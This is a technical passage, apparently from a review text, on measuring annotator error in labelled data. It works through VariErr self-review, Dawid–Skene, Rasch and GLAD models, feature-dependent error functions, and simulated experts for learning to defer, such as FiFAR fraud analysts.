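In such a test by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, four annotators trained in computational linguistics labelled 500 sentence pairs and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label, which produced 1,933 explained labels. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each explanation, shown without a name, made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still stood by their explanation.

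| | Before review | After removing labels their authors rejected | After removing labels that colleagues rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained labels | 1,933 | 1,712 | 1,601 |
| Different labels per sentence pair | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Agreement (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Annotators rejected 11% of the labels they had given and explained themselves, affecting 188 of the 500 pairs. Much of the variation remained, so neither mistakes nor reasonable differences alone can explain the original disagreement. These proportions do not carry over to ordinary data, because the researchers drew the pairs from a collection chosen for disagreement among earlier annotators.

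Self-review is an imperfect test of whether a label was a mistake. Annotators saw their colleagues' reasons before judging their own, so some may have changed their minds even though their first label was not a mistake. One of the two who first chose neutral for the "savor" pair later rejected that reading and accepted entailment. Annotators can also stand by a label that was a mistake. Removing the rejected labels was likely to raise agreement as well.

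Chew and colleagues reanalysed the VariErr data using two definitions of error. When they counted a label as an error if it differed from the consensus, the odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous pairs as on others. This figure is partly circular, because they identified ambiguous pairs from the pattern of the annotations. When they instead counted a label as an error if the annotator who gave it later rejected it, the odds were about a third lower on ambiguous pairs.

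The choice of definition also changed where error rates varied most. Measured against the consensus, they varied more between sentence pairs (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale) than between annotators (0.30). Measured by self-rejection, they varied widely between annotators (1.19) but hardly at all between pairs (0.05). The same labels can therefore look strongly or barely instance-dependent, depending on what counts as an error. The estimate of 0.05 is rough because each pair had only about four labels and few were rejected.

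### How to tell the cases apart

Suppose again that 70% of annotators give a case the label 1. Two people chosen at random agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, whatever the cause. Further evidence can separate the causes:

| Cause of the 70/30 split | Two people agree | One person repeats their own label | Effect of more information | Likely result of reviewing the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
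| Random slips on a clear case | 58% | 58% | Small | People withdraw the wrong label |
| Random guesses on an ambiguous case | 58% | 58% | Can settle the answer | People admit that they cannot tell |
| Lasting differences of view | 58% | 100% | Small | Each side stands by its label |

**Repeat labelling** can show how much disagreement comes from lasting differences of view. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 online workers label 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart. The texts came from four language tasks, 50 from each, and earlier annotators had disagreed strongly about them. Pairs of workers agreed 66.7% of the time, but workers repeated their own label only 74.2% of the time. They contradicted themselves more than three quarters as often as they contradicted each other, so stable differences of opinion played a fairly small role. In *What Does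 Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that for two-way choices the gap between these rates comes entirely from lasting differences between people, and that a single label from each anonymous person cannot reveal this gap.

Repeat labelling is worse at separating slips from ambiguity, because both make people inconsistent. Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that low consistency would identify ambiguous texts, and asked two experts to classify each text as ambiguous, subjective or straightforward. The experts often disagreed with each other, and their classifications did not explain the workers' consistency. The study was small, so it could have missed a weak relationship.

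A changed label may also reflect a new interpretation. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, compared one expert's readings of three Sumerian myths, made months apart. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but named the parts differently. The two sets of names followed much the same sequence, shifted by one step, which random slips would not produce.

More information helps when the case is ambiguous. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) distinguishes uncertainty caused by limited context from disagreement caused by different perspectives, and argues that a remedy for one may not work for the other. In one VariErr item, Tommy brings a picture down on "his head" as "he" steps through a doorway. Three annotators concluded that Tommy had hurt himself, and one of them added that the victim might be someone else. The next lines of the story would probably settle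 this, just as a sharper scan might settle a doubtful X-ray. More context would not settle a disagreement about whether savouring implies delight.

**Adjudication**, in which annotators review a disputed case together, is good at finding slips. Usually they discuss the case until they agree, and any label that someone gives up counts as an error, but this can push a minority into abandoning a sound reading. Weber-Genzel and colleagues avoided that pressure by collecting anonymous, independent judgements of each explanation. Of the 100 labels that fellow annotators' judgements marked as most suspect, 47 were errors according to the later verdicts of the annotators who had given them. A ranking based on the votes of 100 crowd workers found 35, and random choice would find about 15. The comparison favours the fellow annotators, who had read the same explanations as the people giving those verdicts,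 but it suggests that a few people's reasons can be more useful for finding errors than many people's votes.

Collecting annotators' reasons is slow. Labelling and explaining the 500 VariErr pairs took each annotator about 26 hours, and reviewing the explanations took another 15. Where disagreement follows social or professional groups, *NUTMEG* (2025) offers a faster statistical alternative that estimates a separate true label for each group while still filtering out careless answers.

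## Case difficulty and annotator skill

Asking annotators to review their reasons takes each of them hours. A faster way to estimate error rates is to have several people label each case and infer the rates from how often they agree. Some methods let error rates vary only between annotators, while others also let them vary between cases.

### Majority voting

Majority voting treats all annotators as equally reliable. In the X-ray example, a vote among three independent annotators left 4.0% of the labels wrong under uniform noise but 7.6% under the real pattern, because the errors are concentrated in the same blurred images.

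Larger panels widen the gap. The last column below shows a variant in which annotators get 60% of blurred images wrong.

| Annotators per image | Wrong majority labels, uniform 12% | 5% on clear images, 40% on blurred | 5% on clear images, 60% on blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0% | 12.0% | 16.0% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 7.6% | 13.5% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 6.4% | 13.7% |
| 11 | 0.1% | 4.9% | 15.1% |

Voting works only where each annotator is right more than half the time, and below that, extra votes make a wrong majority more likely. In the last column, a very large panel would get every clear image right and every blurred image wrong, so 20% of its labels would be wrong, more than a single annotator's. Error rates above 50% do occur. For example, the early-stage radiology residents who saw wrong AI advice chose the wrong management 54.7% of the time.

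### One confusion matrix per annotator

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied patient records where observers make mistakes and the true answer is unknown. Their model gives each annotator j a transition matrix T^j, often called a confusion matrix, whose entry T^j_cl is the probability that the annotator gives label l to a case of true class c. With two classes, each annotator has two error rates, such as the share of pneumonias missed and the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged. The model assumes that an annotator is equally likely to mislabel any case of a given class, so each annotator's noise is class-conditional.

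The estimation uses the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between guessing the true labels and measuring the annotators against the guess:

1. For each case i, set q_i(c), the probability that its true class is c, to the share of its labels that name c.
2. Estimate each annotator's matrix as if these probabilities were correct. T^j_cl is the sum of q_i(c) over the cases that annotator j labelled l, divided by the sum of q_i(c) over all cases that j labelled. The average of q_i(c) over all cases gives p_c, the frequency of class c.
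3. Recompute each q_i(c) as p_c multiplied by T^j_cl for every label l that the case received, then rescale so that the probabilities for each case sum to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The result is a weighted vote. Suppose half of cases have pneumonia, one reader with a 10% error rate answers "pneumonia", and two readers with 40% error rates answer "no pneumonia". The odds of pneumonia are then (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4, a probability of 80%, so the more accurate reader outweighs the other two.

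The weighting does not help when errors depend on the case. Suppose that three identical X-ray annotators label every image, that half the patients have pneumonia, and that blur is equally common among sick and healthy patients. The three agree on 74.2% of images and split two to one on the other 25.8%. Under a single error rate e, they would split with probability 3e(1 − e), which equals 25.8% when e is 9.5%. The Dawid–Skene model therefore fits these labels perfectly, with the wrong error rates:

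| | Dawid–Skene estimate | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each annotator | 9.5% | 12.0% |
| Unanimous labels that are wrong | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Two-to-one majority labels that are wrong | 9.5% | 24.5% |
| All majority labels that are wrong | 2.5% | 7.6% |

The estimates are too optimistic because the model counts shared errors on blurred images as agreement on the truth. A researcher can't detect this from the labels, since with three annotators and two classes the model has as many free parameters as the data have independent frequencies. With more annotators per image, a researcher could notice that annotators disagree on some images far more than a single error rate allows.

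### Skill and difficulty in test theory

Psychologists who design exams had already faced this problem, because some questions are harder than others. Their models use the logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% at t = 0, about 95% at t = 3 and about 5% at t = −3.

The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, gives each person j a skill s_j and each question i a difficulty d_i:

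P(right answer) = σ(s_j − d_i)

A person whose skill equals the difficulty of the question has an even chance. The two-parameter model, due to the statistician Allan Birnbaum, adds a discrimination k_i for each question:

P(right answer) = σ(k_i(s_j − d_i))

A question with a high k_i sharply separates people whose ability is just above its difficulty from those just below it. When k_i is low, strong candidates are nearly as likely to answer wrongly as weak ones.

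An examiner has an answer key and so knows who got which question right. The standard approach is to choose the skills and difficulties that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable. Since the Rasch formula depends only on the gap between skill and difficulty, the examiner must also fix a zero point, for example by setting the average difficulty to zero.

In the X-ray example, the 5% error rate on clear images corresponds to a gap of 2.94 between skill and difficulty, and the 40% rate on blurred images corresponds to a gap of 0.41. Blur therefore adds about 2.5 units of difficulty. A reader with one unit less skill would mislabel 12.5% of clear images and 64% of blurred ones. The Rasch model can produce error rates above one half on cases that are hard enough.

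### Difficulty without an answer key

Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009), adapted these models to labelling, where there is no answer key. Their model, GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties), covers tasks with two classes and uses the formula

P(correct label) = σ(k_i s_j)

This is the two-parameter formula with every d_i set to zero. The difficulty of a case is 1/k_i, so on a very hard case k_i is close to zero and every annotator has a nearly even chance of being right. An annotator with zero skill guesses at random, and one with negative skill tends to give the opposite of the true label.

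GLAD also uses the EM algorithm. One step computes the probability of each possible true label from the current estimates of skill and difficulty. The other step updates those estimates by gradient ascent, which improves them in small steps, because no formula gives the best values directly. Whitehill and colleagues assumed in advance that most annotators have positive skill, with an average of 1. Without this kind of assumption, a group of reliable annotators would be indistinguishable from a group that always gave the opposite answer.

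*Whose Vote Should Count More* (Whitehill et al., 2009) tests whether difficulty matters by simulating 50 annotators labelling 1,000 images, half of them hard. All annotators were right on easy images. On hard ones, good annotators were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. Majority voting got 11.2% of the labels wrong, the Dawid–Skene method 8.4% and GLAD 4.5%. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad annotators as 25 to 1, but majority voting would then make almost no errors. The reported figures fit the reverse ratio, with only two good annotators among the 50.

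The Dawid–Skene method does worse than GLAD because it averages each annotator's accuracy over easy and hard images. A bad annotator is right on 77% of all images and a good one on 97.5%, so Dawid–Skene gives the good annotator's vote about three times the weight of the bad one's. On a hard image, the good annotator's vote should have about 18 times the weight.

On real data the gain was smaller. Twenty online workers judged whether each of 160 photographs showed a Duchenne smile, which involves the muscles around the eyes. GLAD's labels matched the verdicts of two certified experts on 78.1% of the photographs, and the majority vote matched them on 71.9%, a difference of ten photographs.

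GLAD cannot represent a case that misleads competent people, because an annotator with positive skill always has at least a one-half chance of giving the correct label, however hard the case. Ruvolo, Whitehill and Movellan call misleading cases "tricky" in *Exploiting Structure in Crowdsourcing Tasks via Latent Factor Models*. On these cases, someone with moderate skill falls for the wrong answer, while a complete novice would do better by guessing. The chess positions in which stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones are real examples.

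Their remedy is to give each annotator and each case several hidden factors instead of one. With two factors, the formula is

P(correct label) = σ(a_j1 b_i1 + a_j2 b_i2)

plus a term for an annotator's bias towards one class. A negative b makes a case tricky for annotators with a high value of the matching a. The extra factor also allows for specialists. In their example, a specialist is right on 95% of cases in one area and 70% elsewhere, while a generalist is right on 80% of everything. A single skill score cannot describe both people, since each is better than the other on some cases.

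On the smile photographs, the model with three factors reached 77.5% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for GLAD and 72.9% for majority voting, averaged over 100 runs that each left out a fifth of the labels. With one factor, it did no better than GLAD. Certified experts agree on these smiles only about 80% of the time, so the comparison cannot distinguish very precisely between good methods.

### From labelled cases to new ones

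GLAD infers a photograph's difficulty entirely from the labels on that photograph. The model doesn't use the image itself, so the estimate gives no information about the next photograph's difficulty. At best, a researcher can assume that a new case has average difficulty. An error function of the features, ρ_y(x), does apply to new cases, since it links the chance of error to something measurable, such as blur.

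Yan, Rosales and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling annotator expertise*, estimate such a function for each annotator. In their model for two classes, the probability that annotator j labels a case with features x correctly is

1 − ρ_j(x) = σ(w_j · x + g_j)

Here g_j sets annotator j's general accuracy, and w_j contains one weight per feature, showing how much that feature helps or hinders j. The error rate may differ between annotators and between cases but not between the two classes. The model includes a classifier of the same shape, which predicts the true label from the features:

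P(y = 1 | x) = σ(v · x + h)

The EM algorithm fits both formulas together. One step computes the probability of each case's true label from the classifier and the annotators' labels, weighting each annotator by their estimated accuracy on that kind of case. The other step uses a numerical search to improve the weights in both formulas.

For the X-ray annotator, let x be 1 for a blurred image and 0 for a clear one. Then g is 2.94 and w is −2.54, and the formula gives an error rate of 5% on clear images and 40% on blurred ones, including blurred images that nobody has labelled. If three annotators with these error rates all answer "pneumonia", and the classifier gives pneumonia a probability of 50%, the combined probability of pneumonia is about 99.99% for a clear image but only 77% for a blurred one.

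The logistic form lets each feature either raise or lower the error rate as it increases, but not both. It therefore cannot describe a reader who struggles with images that are either too dark or too bright, unless the researcher adds a feature for that. Researchers can also use the formula to generate errors, and simulated fraud analysts use an error function of much the same shape.

In *Learning from multiple annotators with varying expertise*, Yan, Rosales and colleagues (2013) tested the model on four standard datasets with five simulated annotators. Each annotator was always right on one cluster of similar cases and wrong 35% of the time elsewhere. Without any true labels, the model reached an AUC of 0.83 to 0.93, compared with 0.90 to 0.95 with all the true labels. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5.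 The annotators' independent errors helped, since every case had one annotator who was always right and four who were usually right.

The evidence from real experts is more limited. In one test, three radiologists labelled 75 suspicious regions in mammograms, and biopsies supplied the true labels. A model trained on 40% of the regions had an AUC of 0.82, better than any of the radiologists, but its training set had only 30 regions. In another test, five cardiologists labelled ultrasound recordings of 220 hearts. For each case, the model chose the cardiologist it rated best. A classifier trained on the chosen cardiologists' labels did better than one trained on the labels of a randomly chosen cardiologist. The true labels in this test were the cardiologists' majority votes, so choosing whoever tends to agree with the others partly improves the score.

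### Neural networks for annotator and case

Yan and colleagues used at most a few dozen features, and their formula does not carry over easily to raw photographs. More recent models replace it with neural networks that output a full transition matrix T^j(x) for each annotator and case, but each annotator supplies too few labels to train a network.

Li and colleagues address this by assuming that annotators resemble one another:

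1. They select images whose noisy labels point so strongly to one class that it is safe to treat that class as the right one.
2. On these images, they train one network to predict the transition matrix T(x) for the pool of annotators as a whole.
3. They copy the network for each annotator and retrain only its last layer on that annotator's labels.
4. They link annotators whose last layers are similar and let linked annotators share information.
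5. They train the final classifier, using the estimated matrices to correct for the noise.

Their theory supports the second and third steps. The guarantee for a network trained from scratch on one annotator weakens as the network grows and the number of labels shrinks. With the shared starting point, the guarantee depends little on the size of the network if the annotators are similar enough.

To test the method, Li and colleagues simulated 300 annotators with about two labels per image. They also used CIFAR-10N and LabelMe, a set of photographs in eight classes with 2.5 human labels per image. The table shows the accuracy of the final classifier.

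| Method | CIFAR-10, simulated, 10% noise | CIFAR-10, simulated, 50% noise | CIFAR-10N, human labels | LabelMe, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 79.3% | 47.0% | 81.0% | 77.9% |
| Dawid–Skene | 83.3% | 72.7% | 80.7% | 80.3% |
| One T(x) for all annotators | 82.7% | 60.5% | 83.3% | 85.6% |
| T^j(x) for each annotator | 83.3% | 77.2% | 84.0% | 86.7% |

Modelling the annotator as well as the case helped mainly under heavy simulated noise. The simulation suited the method because its 300 annotators were split into three groups of 100, with identical noise within each group, though the method also led when the researchers varied the number of groups. On the two human-labelled datasets in the table, it gained about one point over a model that did not account for who gave each label, and letting errors depend on the case helped more than letting them depend on the annotator.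 On a third human-labelled dataset, of music clips, a rival method did better.

### Too few labels per case and per annotator

Datasets used for these models usually have one to four labels per case. Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2024), in *Annot-Mix*, compared methods on eleven such datasets, five with human labels and six in which neural networks trained on different data stood in for raters. Their own model has a classifier and a second network that estimates a confusion matrix for each annotator and case. Training also uses mixup, which blends pairs of examples to make individual wrong labels harder to memorise. Here, each blend combines two cases, their annotators and their labels.

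They compared it with eight other models that estimate annotators' errors while training the classifier. The next table shows accuracy on four of the datasets and how many of the eight models did worse than a plain majority vote.

| | LabelMe | CIFAR-10N | CIFAR-100N | Flowers102 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | people | people | people | simulated |
| Labels per case | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
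| Labels per annotator | 43 | 68 | 96 | 152 |
| Free entries in one confusion matrix | 56 | 90 | 9,900 | 10,302 |
| Annotator models below majority vote | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Majority vote | 85.5% | 79.1% | 53.2% | 71.5% |
| Majority vote with mixup | 85.1% | 82.8% | 60.2% | 71.8% |
| Annot-Mix | 86.5% | 83.2% | 64.1% | 90.0% |

The number of classes seems to matter most. With 100 classes, even one fixed confusion matrix has about a hundred times as many free entries as the annotator has labels. Most of the models collapsed with this many classes, and several scored below 10% on CIFAR-100N.

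Annot-Mix avoided the collapse, but seven of its eleven points of improvement on CIFAR-100N also came from adding mixup to majority voting, which uses no information about annotators. On Flowers102, nearly all of the gain came from modelling the annotators. The 20 simulated annotators there were designed to differ in expertise and gave wrong labels 67.5% of the time, so there was much more to learn about each of them.

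Classifier accuracy does not show whether the estimated error rates are right. Herde and colleagues checked this by measuring how well each model predicted which annotator would mislabel which case. Annot-Mix scored an AUC between 0.82 and 0.94. This check was possible only on the six simulated datasets, because the human-labelled datasets had no error-prone annotator labels for their test cases. The study therefore does not show how well such models recover the error rates of real people.

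Collecting more cases with only one or two labels each would not determine the annotators' error rates. Consider a two-class task in which all cases have the same features x. If r annotators label each case, there are 2^r possible combinations of answers, whose frequencies provide 2^r − 1 independent numbers. There are 2r + 1 unknowns: the share of cases that are truly positive and two error rates per annotator.

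| Labels per case | Numbers the labels provide | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |

With one or two labels per case, many combinations of error rates explain the data equally well, even with unlimited cases. Three labels per case are just enough, but only if the annotators err independently on cases with the same recorded features. If x leaves out something that makes a case hard for everyone, such as blur, the estimates go wrong in the same way as the Dawid–Skene estimates for the X-rays.

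Models trained on sparse labels depend on additional assumptions, such as a logistic formula or similarity between annotators. Herde and colleagues state that the classifier and the annotator network are not separately identifiable by default, because different combinations of the two can predict the same labels. They start the annotator network at 90% accuracy for everyone, which steers training towards solutions in which people are mostly right. Dawson and Polikar, who had one label per case, trained a model of each annotator to fill in the labels that annotator never gave. The filled-in labels make voting possible but add no new observations of the annotators.

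A more direct remedy is to obtain verified true labels for some cases. Whitehill and colleagues hold these labels fixed during estimation and measure annotators against them. When Yan and colleagues supplied biopsy results for a fifth of the training cases in the mammogram study, the AUC rose from 0.82 to 0.88.

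## Simulated decision-makers with a formula for their errors

A formula that estimates a person's error rate on each kind of case can also be used to simulate errors. The experimenter chooses the weights, applies the formula to a case with a known true label, and uses the resulting error rate to draw at random whether the simulated person gets it right. Much of the work on such simulated decision-makers comes from research on learning to defer, which trains a system to decide which cases a model handles and which go to a person.

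### Why learning to defer needs simulated experts

A system that learns to defer has a classifier, which predicts the true label, and a rejector, which decides whether to use that prediction or ask an expert. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that when all errors count equally, the best policy is to defer a case if the expert is at least as likely to be right on it as the classifier's best guess. If that guess has an 80% chance of being right and the expert is right on 90% of such cases, the case should go to the expert.

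The rejector therefore needs an estimate of the expert's error function, and training the rejector requires the expert's decisions on many cases with known true labels. Testing requires even more data, because the system may send any test case to any expert, so researchers need every expert's decision on every test case. Ordinary work does not produce such records, because usually one person reviews each case. If 50 analysts each reviewed 30,000 cases at two minutes a case, the work would take 50,000 hours.

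When they wrote *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) knew of only two public datasets of real decisions suitable for studying teams of experts. One has 4,374 chest X-rays with readings from 22 experts. The other has 1,471 tweets with about ten labels each from a pool of 170 crowd workers. Each worker labelled about 87 tweets, which is too few to learn how their error rate varies with the content.

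### Experts who know some classes and guess on the rest

The simplest simulated expert is accurate on some classes and not others. For CIFAR-10, Mozannar and Sontag created experts who label every image from the first k classes correctly and guess at random among all ten classes for the rest. With k = 5, such an expert correctly labels all of one half of the images and a tenth of the other half, or 55% overall.

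These errors are class-conditional. The expert labels a blurred cat as reliably as a clear one, so the rejector only has to recognise whether an image belongs to one of the k classes, which is much the same skill the classifier already learns. Alves and colleagues object that such experts do not test whether a method can learn subtler and more varied expertise.

Mozannar and Sontag also tried experts whose errors depend on more than the class. One drew its answers from each image's human labels in CIFAR-10H, so it was wrong most often on images that confused people. It was right 95.2% of the time overall, 91.0% on cats and 97.8% on horses. This expert reproduces real differences in difficulty, but the experimenter cannot adjust its error rate, and it represents an average of many workers, not one person. Another expert classified tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither, and its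 accuracy depended on the dialect. In one version, it gave the right label for 75% of tweets in African-American English and 90% of other tweets, and guessed on the rest.

Some researchers train a second model to simulate the expert. Alves and colleagues describe how Madras, Pitassi and Zemel did this in 2018 with data on criminal reoffending and on health, giving the second model extra features to represent information that only the expert has. A trained model's errors vary from case to case. But the simulated expert and the classifier use the same learning algorithm and mostly the same features, so they may agree far more than a person and a model would. This matters because deferral helps only when the two make different mistakes. If each is wrong on 20% of cases and their errors are independent, a perfect rejector could cut the error rate to 4%, the share of cases where both are wrong.

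Researchers still simulate experts whose accuracy depends on the class. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) used ten simulated experts for each of three image datasets. On the two datasets with ten classes, each expert was always right on eight classes and gave a random wrong label on the other two. Ramgolam and colleagues trained a system to predict, from a few examples of an expert's work, whether that expert will be right. In the hardest test, the system had only 20 labels per expert. With more labels, it soon performed nearly as well as a system trained on all the experts' labels.

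Experts of this kind are unusually easy to learn because they are always right on eight classes and always wrong on two, so one image from each class would show which classes they get wrong. A person whose errors vary within a class would take many more examples to learn, so the result probably overstates how quickly such a system could adapt to real people.

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, simulated dog experts for the large photograph collection ImageNet. Each expert was right on 85% of images of five dog breeds and 75% of images of other dogs, and guessed on everything else. They found that adding experts made a standard training method worse, because the extra options for deferral interfered with training the classifier. The system's error rate rose from 42.7% with four experts to 48.0% with 20.

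They then repeated the comparison with real annotators on two other image datasets. Going from two annotators to eight raised the error rate from 15.2% to 16.7% on one and from 1.3% to 3.4% on the other. Crude simulated experts were therefore enough to expose this problem, which comes more from the number of experts than from the pattern of their errors.

### A formula for fraud analysts

Alves and colleagues proposed simulated experts whose error rates depend on many features at once. Their public dataset, FiFAR, contains the decisions of 50 simulated fraud analysts. A year later, *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) used the same formula to test a deferral method called DeCCaF on teams of nine analysts.

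Both studies start from *bank-account-fraud* (2022), a set of artificial bank account applications generated from an anonymised real dataset. The version used here has a million applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent. A model trained on the first three months gives each application a fraud score. The bank accepts applications with low scores automatically and sends the rest, called alerts, to the analysts. At the main threshold, the model flags 5% of legitimate applications. It caught 57.9% of frauds in the month used to set that threshold.

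An analyst either rejects or accepts each application. Rejecting a legitimate one is a false alarm, and accepting a fraudulent one is a miss. If fraud is class 1, their probabilities are the two halves of the error function, ρ_0(x) and ρ_1(x). The formula computes a case score s from the features and then both probabilities from s:

s = (w · x + w_M M) / √(w · w + w_M²)

P(false alarm) = σ(β0 − αs)

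P(miss) = σ(β1 + αs)

σ is the logistic function. The features x are rescaled so that numerical ones run from −0.5 to 0.5. M is the model's fraud score, rescaled to be 0 at the alert threshold and 0.5 at the highest possible score. The case score s measures how legitimate an application looks to a particular analyst. When s is high, the analyst tends to accept the application, which leads to few false alarms and many misses.

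| Parameter | What it controls | How DeCCaF sets it |
|---|---|---|
| w, one weight per feature | Which features influence the analyst, and in which direction | Zero with probability 70%, otherwise a random number from a standard normal distribution |
| The weight on the applicant's age | Bias against older applicants | Random, centred on −1 |
| w_M | How much the analyst follows the model's score | Random, centred on −2 |
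| α | The strength of all these influences together | Random, centred on 4 |
| β0 and β1 | The general level of false alarms and of misses | Solved to give a chosen average cost |

A negative weight makes a case look more suspicious as the feature increases. Every DeCCaF analyst has negative weights on the model score and the applicant's age, so each tends to reject applications with high scores and is somewhat biased against older applicants. The first tendency resembles the way people's errors tend to follow an AI's advice.

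Dividing by the square root keeps s unchanged when all the weights are doubled, so α alone sets how strongly the features matter. If α is zero, every legitimate application has the same chance of rejection and the noise is class-conditional. If α is very large, nearly every probability is close to 0 or 1, so the analyst would almost always decide the same case in the same way. Alves and colleagues chose values near 4 to get a wide range of error probabilities.

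Take an analyst with β0 = −2, β1 = −1 and α = 1:

| Case score s | False alarms among legitimate cases | Misses among frauds |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (looks suspicious) | 26.9% | 11.9% |
| 0 | 11.9% | 26.9% |
| 1 (looks legitimate) | 4.7% | 50.0% |

This analyst rejects about one in four legitimate applications that look suspicious and accepts half of the frauds that look legitimate. An analyst with α = 4 would have the same error rates at s = −0.25, 0 and 0.25, a more typical range for the real simulation because the rescaled features are small.

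### Solving for the general error rates

Accepting a fraud costs the bank more than rejecting an honest customer. Alves and colleagues count a miss as 1 and a false alarm as λ, with λ = 0.057 in the main scenarios, so that one miss costs about as much as 18 false alarms. If a share p of alerts is fraudulent, an analyst's average cost per alert is

cost = λ(1 − p) × (false-alarm rate) + p × (miss rate)

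The procedure for DeCCaF works backwards from the cost:

1. Choose the weights and α at random.
2. Choose a target cost at random, centred on the cost of the classifier. If the target exceeds 70% of the cost of rejecting every alert, lower it to that level.
3. Choose a miss rate at random, and calculate the false-alarm rate that gives the target cost.
4. Find the β0 for which the average of σ(β0 − αs) over the legitimate cases equals that false-alarm rate. Find β1 from the frauds in the same way.

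The last step always has exactly one solution, because raising β0 raises every false-alarm probability. A computer can find the solution by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

Suppose that 11% of alerts are fraudulent, λ is 0.057 and the target cost is 3.3 per 100 alerts. If the analyst misses 17% of frauds, the misses contribute 1.87, and the remaining 1.43 allows a false-alarm rate of 28%. An analyst who misses 10% reaches the same cost with a false-alarm rate of 43%, so the two are equally good for the bank even though they make different mistakes.

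The 70% limit keeps out analysts who would do little better than automatic rejection, but it probably also makes the teams more uniform than intended. In the published tests, the classifier's cost exceeded the limit in four of the six scenarios. If it also did so when Alves and colleagues generated the analysts, most analysts in those scenarios received the same target cost. In the main scenario, the analysts' average cost was about 3.3 per 100 alerts, close to the limit of about 3.4, which fits this explanation.

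### Four types of analyst

The 50 analysts in FiFAR belong to four groups with similar average error rates:

- Standard analysts use the model's score and about twelve features on average, and are about as biased by age as the model is.
- Unfair analysts are more likely to reject older customers wrongly.
- Model-agreeing analysts follow the model's score closely.
- Sparse analysts depend on fewer features.

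Alves and colleagues compared two ways of sharing cases among these analysts. The first decides the highest- and lowest-scoring cases automatically and assigns the rest at random. The second uses a model of each analyst's errors to find the assignment with the lowest cost for a whole batch. Both respect limits on each analyst's workload. The table shows the total cost, where lower is better, for batches of 5,000 cases with up to half going to the analysts and no analyst absent.

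| Analysts in the team | Random assignment | Assignment using modelled errors |
|---|---|---|
| All four types | 750 | 768 |
| Standard only | 731 | 777 |
| Model-agreeing only | 814 | 784 |
| Sparse only | 764 | 737 |
| Unfair only | 712 | 682 |

Modelling the analysts' errors helped only with the three special types. Alves and colleagues suggest that these types are easier to model because they have one dominant feature or depend on fewer features. Random assignment did better with standard analysts and with the mixed team, probably because the training data contained too few frauds to estimate the analysts' errors well. A model that used only class-based experts would not have had this problem.

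### Leaning and difficulty

In the worked example, the analyst's false alarms fall as misses rise. This is always true under the formula, because αs enters the two probabilities with opposite signs. The consequences are easiest to see in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and σ converts them back to p.

A false alarm means flagging a legitimate case, so the log-odds of flagging a legitimate case are β0 − αs. The analyst flags a fraud whenever there is no miss, so the log-odds of flagging a fraud are −(β1 + αs). The difference between them is

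−(β1 + αs) − (β0 − αs) = −(β0 + β1)

The case score s cancels out of the gap between the log-odds of flagging a fraud and the log-odds of flagging a legitimate case. For the analyst in the example, the gap is 3 at every s. At s = 0, the analyst flags 73.1% of frauds and 11.9% of legitimate cases, with log-odds of 1 and −2. At s = 1, the analyst flags 50% and 4.7%, with log-odds of 0 and −3.

The gap measures how well the analyst can tell frauds from legitimate cases. The features change how strongly the analyst leans towards accepting or rejecting a case, but not this ability. Feature values that raise the miss rate therefore always lower the false alarm rate. The overall error rate can still vary. If half of the cases at each score are frauds, the analyst errs on 19.4% of them at s = −1 and s = 0, and on 27.4% at s = 1, because the analyst leans more strongly towards acceptance there.

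The formula therefore cannot reproduce the X-ray annotator, who mislabels 5% of clear images and 40% of blurred ones whatever the diagnosis. That annotator's gap is 5.9 on clear images and 0.8 on blurred ones. The formula can represent an annotator who calls too many blurred images "pneumonia", but not one who makes more errors in both directions on blurred images.

A small change would fix this. Let d be a measure of difficulty, such as blur, and add it to both formulas with the same sign:

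P(false alarm) = σ(β0 − αs + d)

P(miss) = σ(β1 + αs + d)

The gap is now −(β0 + β1) − 2d, so it shrinks as cases get harder. For the analyst in the example, the error rates become:

| Case score s | False alarms, d = 0 | Misses, d = 0 | False alarms, d = 1 | Misses, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 26.9% | 11.9% | 50.0% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 11.9% | 26.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 50.0% | 11.9% | 73.1% |

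With d = 1, both kinds of error are more common at every score. The added term works like difficulty in the Rasch model. Setting α = 0, β0 = β1 = −2.94 and d = 2.54 for blurred images reproduces the X-ray annotator.

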